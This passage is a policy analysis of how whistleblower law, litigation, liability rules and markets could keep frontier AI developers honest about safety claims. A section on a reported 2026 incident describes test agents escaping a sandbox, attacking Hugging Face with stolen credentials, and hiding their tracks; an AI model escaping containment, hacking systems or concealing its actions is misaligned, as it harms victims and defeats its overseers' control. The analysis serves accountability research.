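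The person who reports suffers most. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if one labels a researcher disloyal, the others may refuse to hire her. Much of her pay may also be in unvested shares. Suppose an engineer who earns a salary of $400,000 and $1.5 million a year in shares is fired and spends 18 months out of work. Double back pay on her salary would be $1.2 million, but she would have lost $2.25 million in shares. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. They add that a foreign employee may also lose the right to stay in the country, which none of the usual remedies restores.

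### Who can report under SB 53

SB 53's special protection covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The developer may not punish such an employee for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports.

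The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the state's frontier AI rules. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the first condition as much narrower than the federal bill's, because the state defines a catastrophe so restrictively. But a false threshold claim can break the rules by itself, so an employee who reports one doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

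Suppose three people working for the developer with the four biology tests notice something wrong. A grader on the safety team sees that nobody rechecked the three favourable scores. SB 53 almost certainly protects her. An engineer who maintains the computers notices that someone deleted a test run. He probably isn't "responsible" for safety risks, as SB 53 requires, but section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. A biologist hired as a contractor to grade transcripts generally has neither protection. Staff of outside evaluators such as METR are in a similar position, because the developer does not employ them.

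The statute also leaves a gap in protection for people who report honest errors. If the grader thinks her colleagues sincerely and reasonably misread the tests, she may not be reporting a breach, because the good-faith exception excuses a statement based on such a mistake. Her report would then be protected only if she reasonably believed the mistake had created a catastrophic danger, even though the state would very much want to know about the mistake.

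Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who reported every month on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel. Anonymity may offer little protection in practice, since a report about one grading decision could narrow the possible sources to four people.

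Under SB 53, an employee who faces retaliation can ask a court to block the punishment quickly, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. Once she proves that her report contributed to the decision to punish her, the company must meet a high standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, to show that it had other reasons. She can recover her legal fees, but the law doesn't entitle her to a multiple of her lost pay, and its civil penalty doesn't apply to retaliation. She must therefore rely on other laws for most of her compensation.

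### An "illusion" of protection?

The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, an article for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) blamed technology industry lobbying for weakening the bill. Three months later, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) argued that the late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

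The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, argued to the committee that it bars developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report one. He presented the bill as proof that safety does not hold back success. The sponsors could add that the employees it covers are the most likely to have the evidence, and that a bill covering everyone might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

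A safety team member who reports her company's false claim to the attorney general has a favourable burden of proof and a quick route to court, and the company can't use a contract to stop her. Calling her protection an "illusion" is therefore too strong, though the word is fair for contractors. Developers rely on outside experts for some of their most sensitive tests, and a developer can easily drop an expert without giving a reason when the contract is about to end.

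It is not yet publicly known how many people have used the law, because employees' reports are exempt from public records requests and the attorney general's first annual summary of them is not due until January 2027.

New York's frontier AI law has no protections for employees who report, but the state's general labour law provides some. It protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. A contractor in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California.

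### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still lists it as in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from the same month, has its own section on retaliation.

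Grassley's bill would cover contractors and former employees, allow reports to Congress, and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. It would give people up to six years to bring a claim, and sometimes longer. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find serious weaknesses in it. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase new to federal whistleblower law. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a meeting or a promise to run another test.

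They also point out that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state law. No federal statute requires developers to publish threshold claims, so the bill might not protect an employee who reported that her company had lied about one under SB 53, unless she could also show a substantial danger. It also would not cover an evaluator employed by an outside organisation who finds that a developer reported its results selectively. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement, which would include the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

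### European protection and the AI Office's tool

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and the employer has to prove that any punishment was for something other than the report. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the danger is imminent. The directive offers no award, and each country sets its own penalties for retaliation.

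The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, then use a secure inbox to answer the office's questions and learn what it has done about their report. The inbox makes anonymous tips much more useful because investigators can ask for details, such as which test run to request.

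Anyone in the world can use the AI Office's reporting tool, but protection from retaliation depends on national laws in Europe, and most staff of the leading developers work in the United States. If a company in San Francisco fired an engineer for writing to the AI Office, a French or Irish court probably couldn't get her job back. California's SB 53 wouldn't obviously help either, because the authorities it lists for protected reports don't include foreign ones.

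### What companies allow their staff to say

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he had nearly $2 million at stake. After press reports, OpenAI released former employees from the promise. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to give up any award for reporting to the government.

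OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the framework and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. A company can rewrite these promises, but a large developer in California that breaks one in its published framework now also violates SB 53.

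SB 53 would not have prohibited all of OpenAI's old terms. It forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from reporting to the authorities or to certain colleagues. A contract that let her write to the attorney general but barred her from criticising the company in a newspaper would appear to comply.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. He said they were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the post had more than 150 million views.

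Mills (2026), in a *Scoop* headline, called a researcher who quit Anthropic a whistleblower. He left after four months, giving up shares that would have vested after six. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake.

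Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that he considered the risk from current models low. Anthropic responded that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks.

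None of this shows that Anthropic made a false threshold claim. A threshold claim describes what a particular model can do now, and Coxon and Hubinger were talking about future systems. They could be right about the future even if every statement in Anthropic's system cards was accurate. To challenge one of those statements, an insider would need something like a score the company left out, a message showing that the team changed the trigger after the test, or her own account of a meeting where someone overruled the graders.

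The law also treats the two kinds of speech differently. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he probably wasn't a covered employee under SB 53. He posted on social media instead of writing to the attorney general, and he didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected him if Anthropic had dismissed him for the post.

Dissent about risk can still help an investigator. If several people leave the team that tests for biological weapons within a few months, an auditor has good reason to choose that team's records for review and interview those who left. Hubinger's reply is modest evidence that senior staff at Anthropic can agree with a critic in public. It is weaker evidence that a junior tester could safely dispute a particular score, because that would threaten a launch in a way that a general warning doesn't.

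### Can there be an award when the fine is small?

An award is usually a share of the money recovered, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would keep awards small. At the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 per cent, a whistleblower would get between $100,000 and $300,000 from the maximum fine. She would get nothing under the SEC's own rule, though, because it applies only when sanctions exceed $1 million. Even without that threshold, if the state had a 40 per cent chance of proving its case, the largest award would be worth $120,000 on average. Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk. For the average award to match that at the same rate and odds, the fine would have to be about $17 million.

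A small award may be worse than none. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules. When people found the misconduct morally outrageous, offering money added little and could make them less willing to report. A researcher who believes her company is hiding a dangerous model may be less willing to report it if a $100,000 award would make her look motivated by money.

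Existing federal schemes could sometimes pay whistleblowers much more. If a developer deceived investors about its models, an employee could report it to the SEC, whose programme also covers private companies that sell shares. If the developer used a false safety claim to sell a model to the government, the employee could sue under the False Claims Act, as whistleblowers have done over defence contractors' false cybersecurity scores. Neither scheme covers a false statement that misled only the public or a state official.

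California could instead pay a fixed award, funded by a levy on large developers. An insider with a 40 per cent chance of winning a $5 million award would receive $2 million on average. Two awards a year would cost each of six developers less than $1.7 million. The state would pay only after a court or the attorney general had found that a required safety statement was materially false, so a weak tip would earn nothing. It would pay less to anyone who had helped write the false statement, and would pay contractors and outside evaluators on the same terms as employees.

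Honest errors need a different rule, because if the state paid for every report of one, a tester who spotted a mistake in a colleague's grading could earn more by telling the attorney general than by telling the colleague. The state could instead pay only if the employee first reported the error internally and the company failed to correct it within, say, two weeks. The SEC's 120 days would be too long, because the developer might have replaced the model by then.

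## Lawsuits over deception and harm

An employee who reports a false safety claim may have little more than one email and her memory of a meeting. A lawsuit can uncover the rest of the evidence, because a court can order the company to hand over test results, drafts and messages, and make its executives answer questions under oath.

People can sue a developer for misleading them or for harming them, and they have to prove different things. To win a deception case, a plaintiff usually has to show that a statement was false or misleading and that she lost something because of it, such as the price of a subscription she wouldn't otherwise have bought. She can sue even if no disaster has happened. To win a harm case, she normally has to prove that the company's carelessness injured her, but not that the company said anything false. If a developer truthfully announced that its model could help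 people build weapons and then sold it without safeguards, victims would have a strong claim for harm but almost none for deception.

Suppose a developer discarded one of its four biology scores and announced that its model was below the threshold. A drug company that bought access because of the announcement, and had to rebuild its product when the discarded score became known, could sue for deception within months. The victim of an attack planned with the model's help could sue for harm, but she would have to prove what help the model gave and that proper testing would have led the developer to block that help. Nobody can sue for harm if no attack happens, even if the developer tested badly.

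State attorneys general can bring deception cases without finding a customer who lost money, and they can combine deception claims with claims over harm. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive-practices law and the common law. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o, that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that the company's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed". If true, these allegations support both kinds of claim, because a rushed test can make a safety assurance misleading and is also evidence of carelessness.

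### Opening the company's files

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco manufacturers in the 1990s produced about 35 million pages of documents. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent board members a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. People outside a case can also use such evidence. A campaigner at the Economic Security Project cited new evidence from a high-profile lawsuit when she urged California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI over its nonprofit status.

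A company can ask the judge to dismiss a lawsuit before it hands over its internal files, and a plaintiff with only a suspicion will often lose at that stage. A whistleblower's email may therefore be most valuable for getting a case past the motion to dismiss. If the case continues, the company can still ask the judge to keep documents confidential, or settle before anyone reads them in open court.

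In a negligence case, the jury has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. There are few developers and no settled standards, so the defendant's own safety framework is some of the best evidence of what care it thought necessary. American courts generally let juries consider a company's internal rules but don't treat breaking them as negligence in itself, since a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires.

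The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, are suing OpenAI. They compare successive versions of the company's instructions for its models and allege that OpenAI weakened the instructions on suicide before their son's death. They could make this comparison without a leak because OpenAI had published the instructions. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he misused ChatGPT.

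### Why companies may write less down

Lawsuits also give companies a reason to keep fewer records. In 2008 Google, worried about litigation, told its staff to be careful what they wrote and set its internal chats to be deleted automatically by default. Judges in two antitrust cases later criticised the company for losing evidence this way. A developer could discuss a troubling biology score by phone, or have its lawyers run the safety review so that it can claim legal privilege. Privilege doesn't cover the score, but disputes over what it does cover can take months.

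Companies may also promise less. A plaintiff can check "We monitor every agent continuously" against the logs, while "we monitor where appropriate" is nearly impossible to disprove. A safety pledge can itself create legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. The same four companies also face a suit for not stopping, which is described below.

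Other fields protect some kinds of candour. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a safety improvement made after an accident as proof that the defendant was careless, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make such improvements. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, though lawyers can still use the facts its investigators gathered. A legislature could protect a developer's voluntary review of its own mistake in the same way, while keeping the raw results and records of decisions made before release available to plaintiffs. It would also have to require the developer to keep those records, so that a missing file would count against the developer.

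### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. AI agents running on the models escaped onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

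California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a message board and that about 700 of them then joined the attack, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days (Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026)). OpenAI has told the state that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

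As Pho reported, the state found that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" makes that unsurprising. Three of its four categories require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and the result is death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury;
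- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

No reported death, injury or billion-dollar loss followed the Hugging Face attack. The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks, according to the BBC, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). But the category requires deceiving the developer, not just hiding from the victim, and officials would also have had to conclude that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

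The law therefore did not cover a near miss, the least harmful kind of warning a regulator can get. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that raised the risk of serious harm even if they hurt nobody. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company and its controlling foundation in San Francisco on 16 November. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old rule against endangering a whole community, for example with factory fumes.

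The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If he can prove this, he can use the framework both as a promise OpenAI broke and as evidence of the precautions it considered necessary.

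He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. As with the pelvic mesh penalties, the total would depend on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The two defendants would owe $400,000 in total if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 hostile actions. Either sum would matter less to OpenAI than an order controlling how it tests its models.

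OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. According to the Guardian, as cited by Bot Mutiny, he also said most of the cases the company had found were low in severity.

OpenAI may argue that nuisance law doesn't extend this far, and judges have disagreed about its scope. A California appeals court upheld nuisance claims against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta's theory avoids part of that objection because he objects to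 dangerous experiments on models that weren't for sale.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The company called it unprecedented, while Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. He says the company produced public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that the company withheld "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. Now that he has sued, he can demand the records through the court.

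Bonta doesn't cite SB 53 on the title page, but he could still use it through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other statutes. He has practical reasons to prefer the older law, which has no good-faith exception and requires him to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. SB 53 would allow much larger penalties per violation, but OpenAI's lawyers would dispute whether each statement concerned a catastrophic risk.

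The case seems to have gone no further than the filing. A week later, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in his newsletter.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and asks the court to stop further hacking. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

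### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* also rests on the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful: making AI that improves itself, developing general or superhuman AI, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The groups also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, and they want a court order stopping the companies from developing more advanced models.

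None of the five practices is a false statement. The groups base their case on the companies' frank warnings about AI, which they say are "not wrong". They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly.

No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and Meta declined to comment. The companies will probably argue that the groups have no right to sue, because a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations to show in 2023, when it held that staff time spent countering an unlawful practice can count as such a loss. The defendants can also ask the judge to leave such a large question of economic policy to the legislature. The groups don't cite SB 53 on the title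 page of their complaint, and they couldn't collect its penalties if they did. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

This lawsuit gives developers little reason to make honest threshold claims, because one that tested carefully and reported every bad score would face the same order as one that lied. If judges treat warnings as admissions, companies will also have a reason to stop giving them. Bonta's case does more to encourage honesty, because OpenAI could have avoided much of it by giving accurate assurances.

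### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

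Civil courts in most of Europe order far less disclosure than American courts do. The directive will let a claimant who makes a plausible case ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

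A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, not what the company itself knew, so a developer can't rely on this defence if its test missed a danger that a known better test would have found. Member states may exclude the defence in some cases.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. Hugging Face couldn't have used it, and neither can a customer whose only loss is the money they paid for a model that was less safe than advertised. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew them in 2025.

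### When liability works and when it doesn't

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when society should make companies pay for harm afterwards and when it should set safety rules in advance. He argued that the answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

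Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, because each company can choose the precautions that suit it. AI developers know the most about their models, but where the tests are poor, they may not know the risk either. On some questions, the government knows more. For example, a government laboratory with classified data on past weapons programmes can judge a model's advice on pathogens better than most companies.

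A company that can't pay for the harm it could cause has too little reason to prevent it. This is probably the most serious problem with liability for the worst AI risks (the numbers are in the next part).

The threat of a lawsuit is weak if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later, is hard to trace to its source, or is so severe that nobody survives to sue. If someone releases a pathogen that he designed with a model's help, investigators may never identify him. Even if they do, he may have used several models or deleted his conversations. The attack by OpenAI's agents was easier to trace, because it had an obvious victim and OpenAI has records of its own experiments.

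Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts do nothing until somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to pay inspectors every year. With only about six large developers to oversee, the saving would be small. A regulator with 200 staff at $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year, and one mass lawsuit could easily cost more.

For ordinary harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, liability looks good by nearly every criterion. For catastrophes, rules set in advance are better, because the company couldn't pay for the damage and has a good chance of escaping a lawsuit. These problems outweigh the main argument for liability, which is that the company knows more about the risks than regulators do. Shavell thought society should often use both liability and regulation. He argued that obeying the regulations shouldn't automatically protect a company from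 being sued, because it might then take no precautions beyond those required.

### More harm than anyone can pay for

Anthropic amended its share prospectus on 10 November. Two days later, the nonprofits filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which cites the prospectus's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. For comparison, the insurance broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion.

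A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer's model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, and a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance. These figures are invented, but for comparison, investors have recently valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion.

| Who is deciding | Most it can lose | Expected loss avoided each year |
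|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $10 trillion | $5 billion |
| A developer worth $2 trillion | $2 trillion | $1 billion |
| A developer worth $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 million |

Society should want the safeguard, because it avoids $5 billion of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion. Neither developer would buy it to protect itself from lawsuits. Even if a lawsuit would take everything the larger developer has, the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only $1 billion. Raising the damages wouldn't help, since neither company could pay the original amount. The victims would also collect much less than $2 trillion, because most of the developer's value would vanish with its business.

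The smaller developer has a hundredth of the larger one's incentive to do safety work, although its model is just as dangerous. If courts were the only backstop, that incentive would be weakest for the companies with the least to lose.

### Strict liability, compulsory insurance or a safe harbour

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused, however careful it had been. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability claims against AI developers, including strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects. Victims would then have less need to argue about what reasonable testing involves. A company could not defend itself by showing that it sincerely believed a favourable interpretation of its tests, although it could still pay damages only up to what it had.

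In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around that problem. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, courts could add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct risked. If one in 1,000 escapes like the July attack would lead to a $10 trillion disaster, each escape would carry $10 billion in expected harm, and the court would add that amount to the victim's actual losses. The developer would therefore have to pay for the risk while the company still existed and had the money.

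The weakness of Weil's idea is that nobody knows whether the odds of a disaster are really one in 1,000. If all 80 of the losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted had done some damage, the punitive damages would total $800 billion at those odds, or $80 billion if the true odds were one in 10,000. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's losses will seldom be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million, a $10 billion award would be 1,000 times its losses. The idea would probably need legislation, and even then judges might refuse to set a dollar value on a disaster that hadn't happened.

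Compulsory insurance would put more money at stake. If the smaller developer had to carry $500 billion of cover and its insurer priced the risk accurately, the safeguard would cut its premium by $250 million a year, on top of the $10 million it already had reason to spend. The total of $260 million is 26 times the original incentive but still far less than the safeguard costs. If insurers can't tell a one in 1,000 risk from a one in 2,000 risk, they'll charge careful and careless developers the same, and the saving will disappear. Insurers don't have decades of data on AI catastrophes to calculate from, and Anthropic's warning implies that some of the cover may not be available at any price.

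The American nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, Congress decides what to do. If six AI developers each pledged $50 billion, their pool would total $300 billion. That would cover only 3 per cent of a $10 trillion catastrophe, but it would give each company a strong reason to question its rivals' threshold claims. The Act also subsidises operators by limiting their liability, but a legislature could copy the pool without the limit.

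A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many claims over mistakes made by professionals using their AI, if the developers publish details of how their models work and what their limits are. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Such a law could reward the openness that lawsuits discourage, but a company that gains protection by publishing its own account of its model would face little risk for making that account too favourable.

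A better safe harbour would protect only developers that decided in advance which test results would trigger action, kept the raw outputs and let an independently chosen auditor check them. Even then, it should protect them only from punitive damages. Victims should still be able to recover their actual losses, because they didn't choose the developer's tests and may have no other source of compensation.

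## What investors and customers can enforce

A court needs proof before it can punish a company, but shareholders can sell their shares and customers can cancel their contracts on suspicion alone, without waiting for a victim or a prosecutor. Whether they do depends largely on whom the company's false claims hurt.

### Markets punish some wrongs and not others

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers 585 American companies that federal authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38 per cent of their market value when the news came out.

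The economists divided that loss into three parts. A company worth $10 billion would lose $3.8 billion of its value, with about $930 million due to the correction of its inflated share price, $330 million to expected legal penalties, and $2.5 billion to lost reputation. By lost reputation they mean the profits that disappear because customers buy less and because suppliers and lenders demand better terms. This reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

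Polluters suffer much smaller reputational losses. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, leaving little or no loss to attribute to reputation. A summary with the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, puts the sample at 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, extended it to newer cases, and found no significant reputational penalty in either period.

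The likely reason is that false accounts hurt people who deal with the company, while pollution mostly hurts people who don't. A lender that learns a steelmaker faked its profits will charge it more interest, but a carmaker that learns the steelmaker poisoned a river still gets the same steel. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found the same difference among companies punished by British financial regulators. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but only where the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. In a column for VoxEU, they conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties, since those wrongs don't bring reputational losses in the market.

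Whether a false claim about a threshold mainly harms outsiders or the company's own customers depends on the threshold. A bank that uses a model to write software gets the same software whether or not the model could help a stranger make a virus, so a false claim about biological weapons resembles pollution. A false claim about whether the model stays under its operators' control is closer to false accounting, because the first systems the model damages may belong to customers.

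The AI research threshold is unusual because investors might welcome news that a model had crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI as the core of its business. If the news would raise the share price, a false denial would mainly harm shareholders who sold too cheaply.

Market penalties may be somewhat larger than the pollution studies suggest, for two reasons. First, customers who learn that a developer lied about weapons may start to doubt what it tells them about their own data. Second, Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that rely more on promises their partners can't enforce in court. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, describes Anthropic as such a company because it sells "trust and predictability" to banks, insurers and drugmakers. He contrasts it with xAI, which depends more on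 advertising and so has reason to keep users engaged.

Regulators can also turn harm to outsiders into a loss for the company. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year. Investors in an AI developer have a similar reason to care about weapons thresholds if they think the government would pull a dangerous model from sale.

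### Securities law, applied to one sentence

Investors can sell their shares, and American securities law also lets them sue. A share prospectus is a kind of self-assessment, since the company writes it and the SEC doesn't vouch for its accuracy. The law backs it with unusually strict liability. A company might, for example, write "we judge that this model is below the threshold" in its prospectus and be wrong.

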